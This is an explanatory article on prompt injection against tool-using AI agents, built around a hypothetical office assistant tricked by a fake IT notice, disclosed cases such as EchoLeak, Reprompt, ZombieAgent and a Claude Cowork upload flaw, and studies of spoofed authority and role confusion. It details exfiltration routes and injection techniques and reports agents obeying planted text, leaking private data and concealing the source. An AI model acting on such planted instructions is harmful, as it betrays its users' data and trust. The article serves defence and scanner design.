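# Data theft and false authority in attacks on AI agents, and the scanners that look for them

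## How AI agents use tools and how outside text can redirect them

An AI agent is a language model that calls tools in a loop to carry out a task for a user. The tools are ordinary programs that do things like search a mailbox, open a file or web page, or send a message. Strangers wrote much of the text these tools return, and some of it contains instructions. The model may follow these instructions as though the user had given them. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an attacker plants text for this purpose. The planted text is often written to make the agent send out private data, and to look as if it came from someone the agent should obey.

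OWASP, a software security foundation, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition since 2023 of its list of risks for applications built on language models. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections, and a 32% rise in malicious ones that Google measured between November 2025 and February 2026. Since late 2025, OpenAI and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre have both acknowledged that developers can contain the problem but cannot, in practice, solve it. One way to contain it is to use a scanner, a program, separate from the agent, that inspects text or actions and flags suspected attacks.

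### The agent loop

A language model only produces text, and a program around it turns some of that text into action. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's guide to how its models should behave, describes the cycle. A message at the start of the conversation lists the available tools and the syntax for using each. The model generates a message addressed to one of them, which is a tool call. The program runs the tool, adds the tool output to the conversation, and runs the model again. In the formal description in *AttriGuard* (2026), this loop repeats until the model produces text without a tool call, then stops until the user writes again.

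Before each run of the model, the program converts the whole conversation into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. This sequence contains the developer's instructions, the user's request and every tool output so far. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, on the company's coding agent, mentions that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls in one turn. By the end of a long task, most of what the model reads may therefore have come from tools.

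*Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing* (2026) expresses the dependence in notation that, slightly simplified, reads:

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *M*(*T*, (*C*₁, *O*₁), …, (*C*ₜ, *O*ₜ))

Here *M* is the model, *T* the user's task, each *C* a tool call and each *O* the output it returned. Each output remains an input to every later call, so an attacker who controls a single *O* has some influence over everything the agent does afterwards.

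### An office assistant at work

Take an office assistant that works for an employee of a small firm. It can read the employee's email and calendar, open files on the company drive, and send messages. (The set of tools resembles the "Workspace" environment in *AgentDojo* (2024), a widely used test bed for attacks on agents.) The employee asks it to find the email in which a printer proposed a time to discuss the new brochure, to accept if the time is free, and to send the printer the latest draft. A normal run has five steps:

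1. The model calls the email tool with the printer's name. The output is the full text of the printer's message, which proposes Thursday at ten.
2. The model calls the calendar tool for Thursday. The output shows a free morning.
3. The model calls the file tool and gets the latest draft of the brochure.
4. The model calls the message tool with the printer's address, a short acceptance and the draft as an attachment.
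5. The model produces no further tool call, only an answer: the meeting is on and the draft has gone out.

Now suppose that someone has broken into the printer's mailbox. The message is the same, except that the intruder has added a fake notice from the firm's own IT department below the signature. In the notice, the intruder asks for a copy of the customer list to be sent to an outside address before any reply to a supplier.

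Step 1 runs as before, because nothing is wrong with the email tool. At step 2, the model reads the notice and the employee's request in the same sequence. If it treats the notice as an instruction, its next call opens the customer list and the one after that sends the list away. The model can then return to the calendar and finish the original task, and its closing answer to the employee may be word for word the same as it would have been without the attack. The employee did nothing careless. *AgentSys* (2026) explains that such attacks can do more harm than a user's own tampering, partly because a harmless user sets them off merely by asking for data, and partly because an attacker can seed many documents at once and reach many agents.

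A less noticeable attack adds no steps to the agent's task. *AgentSys* also describes injections that corrupt the data an agent relies on, so that it makes tool calls with the wrong arguments. In the example, the planted text could give a "new" address for the printer. The agent would make the same calls in the same order but send the draft to the attacker.

Neither version works every time. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) notes that language models are non-deterministic, so the same planted text may fail in one run and succeed in the next. Researchers therefore run many tests. AgentDojo combines harmless user tasks with attackers' tasks in more than 900 pairings. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that AgentDojo places the attacker's text where outsiders' text would naturally appear, such as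 the body of an email. After the run, AgentDojo checks the state of the simulated office, including, for example, whether a particular message was sent.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

The paragraph in the printer's email is an indirect prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis divide what a model reads into the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's message, and data such as documents and tool outputs. In a direct injection, the user is the attacker and puts the injected text in their own message. In an example from the *Model Spec*, a visitor to a car dealer's sales bot tells it to disregard its instructions and sell a car for a dollar. In an indirect injection, a third party puts the text in the data, and the user is usually among the victims.

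Both work because many applications put instructions and third-party data into one natural-language context. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026) attributes the weakness to the lack of any reliable way to keep the two separate. For agents, *ClawGuard* (2026) locates the weakness more precisely, at the point where the program adds a tool's output to the conversation without checking it.

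A jailbreak, unlike an injection, targets the model's own safety training, to get content that the model's maker trained it to refuse, such as directions for building a weapon. An injection overrides the instructions of an application or a user, and its request may be quite ordinary. Damianakis and Psounis find that some attacks are both, but that each kind can also occur without the other. Making a translation tool write computer code is only an injection, because it breaks only the application's rules. Getting forbidden content from a model that has no developer's or user's instructions to override is only a jailbreak. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, uses it only for attacks that mix trusted and untrusted text, and counts directly tricking a model into an embarrassing answer as jailbreaking. The printer's email is an injection under either definition. The distinction matters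 when buying a scanner, because a filter for weapons or abuse would not recognise a request to forward a customer list.

### Whose instructions should count

Model developers intend some sources to outrank others. The *Model Spec* assigns each instruction a level of authority, and higher levels override lower ones. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, the corresponding document for the Claude models, gives the most trust to Anthropic, then to "operators" (the businesses that build on its models), then to users, though this is "not a strict hierarchy". The two schemes give much the same results for the office assistant.

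| Source of the text | OpenAI | Anthropic | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | Root and System | Anthropic | Rules fixed in training or added by the provider |
| Business that built the agent | Developer | Operator | Standing instructions to the assistant |
| Person using the agent | User | User | The request about the brochure |
| Tool outputs, documents, web pages | No authority | Information, not commands | The printer's email, the calendar, the draft |

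OpenAI also has a "Guideline" level, between the user and no authority, for defaults that context alone can override. Damianakis and Psounis compared several vendors' documents and found differences in how they rank the model's own earlier messages, but they too place tool outputs at the bottom.

The bottom row has an exception, because a user can give authority to a tool output. For example, a programmer who asks a coding agent to add a feature may expect it to follow the project's own instruction files. OpenAI clarified this rule in October 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*, and the notes' summary of the August 2026 revision mentions no change to the ranking. Under the rule, the model should ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask first when an instruction might be intended but could do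 serious damage. An instruction inside a tool output is therefore not proof of an attack, and a scanner that flags every such instruction will also flag many legitimate ones.

The ranking is also only a goal, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. The program around the model labels each message with a role, but the model receives the labels and messages as tokens in one sequence, and it has learned from training how much weight to give them. Text that resembles a message from a higher-ranked source can therefore get some of that source's weight.

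### What data theft requires

Exfiltration means moving private data that the agent can access to a place where the attacker can read it. Willison names three conditions that together make this possible: the agent has access to private data, it takes in text that an attacker could have written, and it can send information out. The office assistant meets all three because it can open the customer list, it reads text from anyone who knows the employee's address, and it sends messages. Any tool that can make a web request meets the third condition, even one that only loads an image, because the request can carry data out.

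This kind of theft fails if any one of the three conditions is removed. Willison regards removing one as the only safe course for people who combine tools themselves. He distrusts products that promise to catch the attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until something gets past. His argument is strong when the agent can work without one of the three. But the brochure task requires all of them, because the agent must read an outsider's email, open a company file and send a message outside the company. Scanners are for agents like this one, which can't do their job without the dangerous combination.

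The printer's email also uses authority spoofing, which means making text appear to come from, or to have the approval of, someone the agent should obey. An attacker can do this in ordinary prose, as in the notice from the "IT department", or by imitating the format of a higher-ranking message. In the printer's email, the false authority serves exfiltration by giving the agent a reason to send out the customer list. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, reports a real attack on Claude that worked the same way, in which a web page posed as a security company's identity check and obtained a user's name, home city and employer.

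Data theft and false authority can also occur separately. A false notice from IT might ask the assistant to delete next week's appointments, which steals nothing, and a planted request for the customer list might claim no authority. A scanner that checks for only one would miss attacks that involve only the other.

### Where a scanner can sit

A defender can intervene at two main points in the attacked run. One is before the agent reads a piece of text, when an incoming scan can check it. For the office assistant, this scan would run at the end of step 1, after the email tool returns the printer's message and before the program appends it to the conversation. It would also check the calendar entries and the brochure, since an attacker may be able to write in those too.

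An outgoing check inspects a tool call, a link or an answer before it takes effect. Here it could stop the agent from opening the customer list, which the employee's request gives no reason to do, or from sending the list to an unfamiliar address. It could also inspect the final answer, before the employee sees it, for links or images that would send data out.

An incoming scan examines the attacker's words without showing what effect they will have, while an outgoing check examines the action itself, after the model has read the planted text. If the email contains only a changed address for the printer, an incoming scan finds a sentence like those suppliers write every day, but an outgoing check can compare the address with the one on file.

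Some agents both scan tool outputs and check actions before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, describes a probe that scans tool outputs and adds a warning when one looks like an attempt to take control of the agent. A second model then evaluates risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool outputs, so text planted in a tool output never reaches it directly.

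### How to measure a scanner

Suppose that the office assistant's incoming scan has checked 1,000 texts, of which 20 were attacks. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless texts | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is the share of real attacks that the scanner flags, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are real attacks, here 18 of 67, or about 27%. Nearly three in four flags are false, even though the scanner flags only 5% of harmless texts, because harmless texts greatly outnumber attacks.

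Many scanners produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless text. Anthropic's check on actions shows the same trade-off, although the company added a second stage of reasoning rather than moving a threshold. The fast first stage alone caught 98.2% of 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts and wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. When the second stage reviewed what the first had flagged, the false-positive rate fell to 0.4% and the detection rate fell to 94.3%. Precision can't be calculated from these figures because the attacks and harmless calls came from separate collections, whose relative sizes don't reflect how often attacks occur in use.

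An agent may ignore planted text that a scanner missed, so a missed attack does not always succeed. The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. It measures the agent and its defences together, while the detection rate measures only the scanner. About 2% of the distinct entries that Damianakis and Psounis collected from two public attack competitions achieved their objective. If a scanner had missed all of those entries, its detection rate would have been zero, but the attack success rate would have been only about 2%.

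## How data leaves an agent

An agent that leaks data to an attacker reads the planted text, collects private data, puts the data into a form it can send, and sends it. The office assistant, for example, collected the customer list and attached it to a message. Each of the four steps leaves a different trace, and a scanner can catch the theft only at a step whose trace it can read.

Security researchers have demonstrated all four steps in commercial products, in thefts they staged themselves. They disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in June 2025, and four more flaws in January 2026: Reprompt in Microsoft's consumer Copilot, a calendar flaw in Google's Gemini, ZombieAgent in ChatGPT, and a file-upload flaw in Anthropic's Claude Cowork. The vendors have since fixed all five. The cases differ most in the last two steps, which get the data out.

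### What each step leaves behind

An incoming scan can examine the planted text at the first step, even if the user never sees it. The document in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, a January 2026 report by the security firm PromptArmor, contained white text in one-point type. This hides text from people, but not from a scanner that receives the same extracted text as the model. The scanner needs all the text that the model gets. *Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in the titles and descriptions of web pages, which its agent fetched automatically to preview a link. Planted text can also be in a project's setup files or a tool's description, which the program may load without any tool call.

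An agent usually collects the data through tool calls that look like its ordinary work, and only a comparison with the user's request shows that they are out of place. Opening the customer list, for example, would be normal if the employee had asked for a mailing. Sometimes the agent needs no tool call to collect the data, because it is already in the conversation. An agent that has been working on an employee's contracts can leak their contents without opening any more files.

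Stolen data leaves the agent in something the agent writes, such as a web address, an attachment, or the description of a calendar event. A program can search that text for known private strings, such as a password or a customer's name. The search fails if the model has reworded or encoded the data, or split it into pieces that each look harmless.

Sending data out leaves a tool call or network request in the victim's logs and a record on the attacker's side. The victim's logs may be of little help afterwards. *How we contain Claude across products*, Anthropic's May 2026 account of its own security failures, explains that when a poisoned tool output has led an agent to send data out, the log contains only a successful, authorised call. Anthropic's engineers therefore prefer to inspect tool outputs live, although this slows the agent down and misses some attacks. An investigator who has kept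 the tool outputs as well as the calls can at least look for the text that caused the theft.

### Addresses the model writes or opens

A web address can carry data. The server that receives a request gets the full path and parameters of the address, so the server's owner can read anything the model wrote there. To steal data this way, an attacker needs planted text that makes the model put private data into an address on the attacker's site, and something that requests that address. A user might request it by clicking a link in the answer, or an agent with a browsing tool can open the page. If the address belongs to an image, the app that displays the answer will usually request it at once, without a click or a tool call, so a scanner that inspects only tool calls would miss the theft.

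#### EchoLeak

The EchoLeak attack sent data out through an image. Aim Labs, Aim Security's research arm, found the flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's email, files and chats. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker only had to send an employee an email, which the employee did not have to open. When the employee later asked Copilot a question about work, Copilot could retrieve the email, which Aim Labs had written to look relevant to many subjects. Copilot then wrote an answer containing an image and put the most sensitive information it could find into the image's address. When the employee's app requested the image, the request delivered that information to the attacker.

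The attack exposed everything in Copilot's context at that moment, including the chat history, the emails and files it had retrieved for the question, and the names of the user and the organisation. The employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken image. The planted text also included an instruction not to mention the email, so the answer did not identify the email as the source of the attack.

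Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, and both made it public in June. In *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, Reddy and Gujral (2025) found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw against a real victim. They write that Copilot now strips certain links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's context in some situations. With those options on, Copilot may ignore an outside email that the employee needs.

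A scanner could have detected EchoLeak either in the incoming email or in the outgoing answer. Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions scanned the email, but the attack got past it and past Microsoft's limits on outside links and images. Ravia explains that such an email is hard, though not impossible, to detect because its instructions could pass for instructions to the employee. He considers the most telling sign to be a request from outside the company for information beyond the email itself. The finished answer contained an image address with company information in it. A scanner could have found this by checking the answer before the app displayed it, but not by checking tool calls.

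#### Reprompt

An agent can leak data through the web addresses it requests. *Reprompt*, a report by Varonis, the data security company that found the flaw, describes such an attack on Copilot Personal, Microsoft's assistant for consumers. The victim clicked one link, which led to Microsoft's real Copilot site. The link contained a prompt that Copilot ran as if the victim had typed it. The prompt made Copilot contact the attacker's server, and each response from the server contained the next instruction. Copilot sent its answers to the server in the addresses it requested. The exchange continued even after the victim had closed the chat.

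Varonis obtained the user's name and location and a summary of the last conversation this way. Varonis says an attacker could also have asked for other data, such as the files the user had opened that day or the user's holiday plans. The attack also got round Copilot's safeguards against sending personal data to outside sites. Microsoft patched the flaw in January 2026, according to TechRepublic's *How ‘Reprompt’ Attack Let Hackers Steal Data From Microsoft Copilot* (2026), but Varonis does not describe the patch. Reprompt did not affect business customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in June 2026 Varonis reported SearchLeak, a similar attack on Copilot's enterprise search that also began with a prompt inside a link.

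Reprompt is hard to detect by scanning incoming text because the attacker's opening prompt arrived as a user message. A scanner that checks only tool outputs would have skipped it. Even a scanner that checked the prompt could not have found the attacker's later instructions there, because they came in responses from the attacker's server. Scanning each response could have detected them. In outgoing traffic, the attack appeared as a series of requests to an unfamiliar site, with personal details in the URLs.

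Checks on outgoing data can also fail when a user submits an attacker's instructions. In a February 2026 exercise that Anthropic describes, a researcher tricked an employee into giving the coding agent Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work. One step in the prompt was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. A check that compares the agent's actions with the user's request finds no mismatch, because the request itself includes the theft. Anthropic concludes that only hard limits on which files the agent can read and which addresses it can reach would have stopped the theft.

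The attack on Claude that posed as an identity check also sent data out through page fetches. Willison reports that Claude's fetch tool opened only addresses that the user had typed or that came from a search or an earlier page, which ruled out the simplest thefts. The attack got around this rule, and by July 2026 Anthropic had stopped the tool from following links on pages it had fetched.

### Tools that write

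Many agents have tools that can leak data by writing it where other people can read it, such as in an email, a calendar event or a comment on a shared document. Praetorian, a security firm quoted by The Hacker News, warns that any field, log, database entry or file an assistant can write to may become a way for data to leave, however well the developer has secured the chat window.

Miggo, an application security company, demonstrated this with Google's Gemini and a calendar invitation. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) explains that Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events to answer questions about a user's schedule. Miggo's researchers sent the victim an invitation with planted text in its description. Nothing happened until the victim asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether they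 had any meetings on Tuesday. According to the passages of Miggo's report in The Hacker News, Gemini then summarised the victim's meetings for a whole day, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and gave the victim a harmless answer. Under many companies' calendar settings, the attacker could see the new event and read the details of private meetings in it.

SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) reports that Google had already dealt with the flaw when Miggo published its findings on January 19, 2026. The Hacker News gives no details of the change.

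An incoming scan could have examined the invitation's description when Gemini read the calendar. Scanning at that point is important because the invitation may have arrived days before anyone asked about Tuesday, and an email filter may not check calendar entries. A check on outgoing actions with access to the user's question could easily have detected that Gemini created an event when the question only required reading. A monitor that watches for traffic to unfamiliar websites would have missed the theft because the data never left Google Calendar.

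An agent can also leak data through a message to its own user. In May 2026 Willison described a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, an agent that could email its user without asking for approval. The emails could contain images from outside websites, and when the user opened an email, the request for an image could send the outside site a link for downloading the user's files. A check on such emails therefore has to examine their contents as well as the recipient, even though the user is entitled to the data.

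### A permitted service where the attacker has an account

Some developers restrict an agent's network access to a short list of approved sites. This blocks requests to an attacker's own server, but it fails if the attacker can receive data through a site on the list.

PromptArmor found such a gap in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, two days after its release in January 2026. In the demonstration, the victim gave Cowork access to a folder of property files, uploaded a document found online that claimed to teach Claude a new skill, and asked for an analysis of the files. Text planted in the document told Claude to upload the largest file it could find to Anthropic's own file storage service, using a key to the attacker's account. The network filter let the upload through because Cowork needed to reach Anthropic's servers to work, and Cowork never asked the victim for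 approval. The upload gave the attacker a loan document with financial figures and partial social security numbers.

PromptArmor used Claude Haiku, a small model, for this demonstration. In a test with a different planted document, the larger Claude Opus 4.5 sent out customer records by the same route. The security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Anthropic's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the weakness but had not fixed it.

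Anthropic later fixed the flaw with a small program that sits between Cowork and Anthropic's servers and passes only requests that carry the session's own credentials. Anthropic's engineers had thought of the list of approved sites as a list of safe destinations. They now advise treating each entry as permission to use every function the site offers, which in this case included uploads to any customer's account.

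An incoming scan could have read the planted text in the document, even though the victim could not. An outgoing scan could not have identified the upload by its destination, because Cowork's normal traffic went to the same place. But the upload command contained a key that belonged to neither the user nor the session. Anthropic's fix relied on checking the key, which had to happen on the user's machine because Anthropic's servers could not distinguish a request from Cowork from any other customer's.

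Companies other than Anthropic have also approved sites that could be used to steal data. In January 2026 Willison wrote about the email assistant Superhuman, which allowed images from a Google domain that also hosts Google Forms. Text planted in one email got the assistant to submit to the attacker's form the contents of dozens of other emails, some of them financial, legal or medical. Superhuman issued a fix. In a case from September 2025, the business software company Salesforce had left an expired domain on its list, and the researchers who found it registered the domain.

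### Memory that carries an instruction into later sessions

Some assistants store notes about the user and load them at the start of each new conversation. An attacker needs to get an instruction into these notes only once, because the assistant then loads it in every later session, long after the user has closed the file or email it came from. The notes do not send anything to the attacker, so the data still has to leave by one of the routes above.

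In *ZombieAgent*, the security company Radware demonstrated a version of this attack on ChatGPT, which it calls persistence. The user shared a file with ChatGPT, and text planted in the file got ChatGPT to store two rules in its memory. One told it to read a particular email from the attacker before answering any message, and to do what the email asked. The other told it to save any sensitive information the user mentioned. From then on, ChatGPT carried out the attacker's task before each reply, in new chats as well as the old one.

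The exposed data included the user's chat history, stored memories, and the contents of connected accounts such as Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub. ChatGPT sent it out by opening web pages from OpenAI's servers, so no trace appeared on the user's computer. Radware also used the memory to do damage without stealing anything, by altering a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. In another variant, ChatGPT collected addresses from the user's inbox so that the attacker could send the same malicious email to each one.

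The ZombieAgent attack bypassed OpenAI's limits on opening web addresses and on combining memory with connected accounts. Radware reported the flaw on September 26, 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on December 16. SecurityBrief's *'ZombieAgent' flaw exposes blind spots in ChatGPT AI* (2026) covered the disclosure on January 8. According to Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*, a news aggregator's summary, OpenAI responded by stopping ChatGPT from opening most links that come from emails.

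A scanner had more opportunities here than in the other cases. It could have examined the file and then the unrequested change to the memory. In every later session, it could have examined the stored rules as the program loaded them, the attacker's email, and the run of requests to an unfamiliar site. But a scanner that checks only new documents examines the file only once, and if it misses the planted text, it never checks the stored copy. Anthropic expects classifiers that run at the start of a session to become more common for this reason. Its own agents also reload instruction files and saved work from earlier sessions, where planted text can survive.

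### The Silent Egress experiment

The five cases prove that the thefts were possible, but each is a demonstration by people who wanted it to work. They provide little evidence of how often an agent obeys an attacker, or how often the user could have noticed. Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay measured both in February 2026 with a small agent that they ran on their own machines.

The agent used Qwen2.5 7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters. In every run, the user asked it to summarise a web page, which it fetched automatically. The page contained an instruction to send a secret from the conversation to the researchers' collection server. The researchers placed this instruction in the page's title, description, body or the text of a link. The agent reached the page either directly or through a chain of redirects, and the instruction asked for the secret either whole or in four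 pieces. The researchers ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times, for a total of 480 runs.

The agent sent at least one request to the collection server in 423 runs, or 88%. Redirects had little effect, as did the instruction's place on the page when it asked for the whole secret. Splitting the secret mattered more. The agent made a request in 238 of the 240 runs that asked for the whole secret, but in only 185 of the 240 that asked for pieces, probably because a small model follows longer instructions less reliably. But splitting also makes the theft harder to notice, because a four-character fragment can pass for routine technical data.

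In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary that the user received was harmless, so a scanner that read only the agent's final answers would have missed nearly all of these thefts. In EchoLeak, however, the data left through the answer itself. A scanner therefore needs to check both answers and tool calls.

Lan and colleagues also ran 120 trials with harmless pages, and the agent never contacted the collection server. They describe this as a false-positive rate of zero. The result shows that the planted text caused the requests, but it does not show how often a scanner would flag legitimate requests by mistake. The harmless pages gave the agent no reason to contact that server and no address for it, so the agent could hardly have done so by accident. A real scanner has to pick out the malicious request from all the legitimate ones without having the attacker's address in advance.

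The team then tried several defences on one of the easiest attacks, with 30 runs for each. Telling the model never to follow instructions from web content cut successful requests from 100% of runs to 67%. Marking the page's text as untrusted had no effect by itself, but combining the two measures cut the share to 57%. A list of approved sites blocked every request, although the model tried to send one in all 30 runs. This was a favourable test for the list because the attacker's site was not on it, whereas the attacks on Claude Cowork and Superhuman used routes that those products' lists allowed.

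Two more filters searched outgoing addresses, one for words like "password" and the other for random-looking strings. No data got out in these runs either, but the result is hard to interpret. The model attempted a request in 23% of runs with the first filter and 0% with the second, compared with 100% without them. A filter that acts after the model makes its request should not change how often the model tries. The paper suggests that the model avoided random-looking strings because it was being monitored, but describes nothing that would have told the model about the monitoring.

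A test on a single 7B model can show that the whole chain works and that a normal answer is no evidence of a safe run, but it can't establish a success rate for other agents. The researchers put the secret directly into the conversation, so the agent didn't have to find it, and gave the model almost no standing instructions. They acknowledge that this favoured the attacker. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple planted text and more capable models may follow planted instructions more faithfully. Later figures are evidence against that as a general rule. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, and in 5–6% of cases when they could adapt and try 100 times. The two tests differ too much for a direct comparison, but the gap is wide enough that 88%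 is not a reasonable estimate of the success rate against a current frontier model. The higher rate over 100 attempts also shows that a low rate on single attempts may not hold against a persistent attacker.

### What a scanner can see for each way out

In all five product cases, the planted text reached the model as readable text, so an incoming scan could have examined it if the scan covered the right source. The evidence available to an outgoing scan varies much more. The table lists the incoming and outgoing evidence for each route.

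| Way out | Case | Visible on the way in | Visible on the way out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image or link in the answer | EchoLeak | The outside email, when the assistant retrieves it | Private data inside an address in the answer, with no tool call |
| Page the agent opens | Reprompt | The ready-made prompt in the user's place, then each response from the attacker's server | Repeated requests to an unfamiliar site, with personal details in the addresses |
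| Tool that writes | Gemini calendar | The description of the invitation | A new event full of meeting details after a question that only required reading, with no traffic to an outside site |
| Permitted service | Claude Cowork | Text in the document that the user cannot see | An upload to a normal destination with another account's key |
| Stored memory, combined with another route | ZombieAgent | The shared file, then the stored rules and the attacker's email in each later session | A change to memory that the user did not ask for, then page requests unrelated to the user's question |

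## How attackers fake authority, and why models believe them

An agent leaks data by one of these routes only if it first acts on the planted text. Attackers often make the text look as if it came from someone in charge so that the agent will act on it. In the printer's email, the intruder wrote as the firm's IT department. The table shows this form of false authority and four others, each as it might appear in the same email.

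| Form | What the attacker fakes | In the printer's email |
|---|---|---|
| Structural spoofing | The format of a higher-ranking message | Text that imitates the labels the program puts around the employee's own messages |
| Authority claim | A person or office, in ordinary prose | A notice that claims to come from the IT department |
| Forged approval | A decision that someone has already made | A remark that the employee agreed last week to share the customer list |
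| Instruction in an error message | A fault that the agent has to repair | An apparent failure of the email tool, with sending the list elsewhere as the remedy |
| Forged data field | A fact that the tool itself normally supplies | Text that looks like a second email, with the IT manager's name in the sender field |

Attackers combine these forms. In one AgentDojo template that Damianakis and Psounis analyse, the attacker puts a message inside a tag that marks it as information for the model, writes as though they were the user, and adds a step for the model to do before the user's own task.

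### The line between format and prose

Damianakis and Psounis published a taxonomy of injections, PIAtlas, in October 2026. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask what else in the text an attacker could change to make a model comply. They find six such parts, and each defines a class:

- **Instruction manipulation** changes the instruction itself, for example by cancelling earlier instructions or marking this one as important.
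- **Structural spoofing** changes the apparent source of the text through its format.
- **Obfuscation** changes how legible the text is to a checker, for example by encoding or translating it.
- **Social engineering** adds a reason to comply, such as a claim of rank, consent or urgency.
- **Scenario framing** changes the situation, for example by declaring a game or a special operating mode.
- **Output coercion** restricts the form of the answer, for example by forbidding a refusal.

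False authority counts as structural spoofing when it is shown through tags, special tokens, formats or fake tool results, and as social engineering when it is claimed in prose. Each label applies to the shortest stretch of text that makes the change, so one attack can have several labels. This rule seems workable. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack texts, and its labels closely matched those the first author assigned to a sample of 300 without seeing the model's. People who had no part in designing the classes might agree less.

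The notice from the "IT department" is social engineering because it makes its claim in sentences. If the intruder put the same sentences inside a tag that presents them as a notice to the model, the attack would also use structural spoofing, even if the tag named no sender. Urgency is instruction manipulation when it comes from marking an instruction as important, but social engineering when it comes from a deadline in the real world.

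A forged reply from the employee, quoted at the bottom of the email, is harder to classify and would probably be labeled both social engineering and structural spoofing. The claim that the employee has consented is social engineering. But attackers usually set off a fake quotation with separators and header lines, and Damianakis and Psounis classify fake email blocks from an earlier competition as structural spoofing.

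A genuine email is the hardest case for a scanner. Suppose an employee's manager writes that she needs the customer list before a board meeting at noon. Her email contains a command, a claim of authority and a real-world deadline, so it would get the same labels as a forgery. Damianakis and Psounis designed the labels this way so that annotators wouldn't have to guess the writer's intent. Their classes describe how a known attack was built and can't show whether a text is an attack. A scanner that treated rank plus urgency as proof of an attack would flag all of this manager's urgent requests.

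Format is better evidence, because a manager has no reason to put imitation role labels in an email, although a security bulletin or a programmer's notes might contain them. Structural spoofing and social engineering also call for different defences. Damianakis and Psounis recommend keeping instructions and data structurally apart to counter spoofing, and their recommendations against social engineering include verifying authority outside the prompt.

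Structural spoofing and social engineering both occur in practice, but many real attacks use neither. Damianakis and Psounis found structural spoofing in five of thirteen publicly disclosed incidents from 2024 to 2026, and social engineering in two. Attackers facing a live defence used both far more often. In a sample of 4,000 attack texts from LLMail-Inject, a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant, 76% contained structural spoofing and 67% social engineering, about twice the shares in standard benchmarks.

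### Role confusion

The role label on each message should let a model recognise that a request in a web page did not come from the user. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) argue that models instead infer who is speaking largely from how the text sounds.

To test this, Ye and colleagues needed to measure which role a model internally assigns to a piece of text. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, and the researchers trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict a token's role from these numbers. For training data, they took passages of ordinary web text and wrapped each one in five labels in turn: system, user, the model's reasoning, the model's answer, and tool output. Because the words were the same under every label, the probes could learn only the effect of the label. In ordinary conversations, text with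 a user label also tends to sound like a user, so a probe could have learned either signal.

The researchers then applied the probes to text whose label and style disagreed. They put users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool labels, the same situation as when a web page contains something that sounds like a request. In four open models, the probes gave an average probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from the user, and at most 20% that it was tool output. If the label determined the result, the probes would have identified nearly all of the text as tool output. With the correct user label, the average probability that the text came from the user was 84% to nearly 100%, and the wrong label lowered it by only 3 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

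Ye and colleagues call this probability "Userness", and they tested whether it predicts theft. They wrote 212 templates around one fixed command to send out a file. Some templates stated that the text came from the user or from another role, and others imitated the message headers of other models. The researchers placed each template in a randomly chosen web page and asked an agent to summarise the page. They measured Userness only on the command, which never changed, so any differences in the score came from the surrounding text.

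Across 1,000 attempts, the agent sent out the file in 2% of those with the lowest Userness and 70% of those with the highest, and the rate rose steadily in between. Templates that named the user as the source made up only 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by Userness. A plain sentence about where the text came from could therefore have much the same effect inside the model as a real label. PIAtlas's distinction between format and prose is useful to someone building a scanner, but it may make little difference to how the model processes the text.

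The experiment shows that Userness predicts an attack's success, but not that it causes it, because a template that makes a command sound like the user's might also make it more persuasive in some other way. Ye and colleagues partly address this by showing that Userness still predicted success among templates that declared the same role. They also report that text imitating a model's own private reasoning succeeded against several models that resisted ordinary injections.

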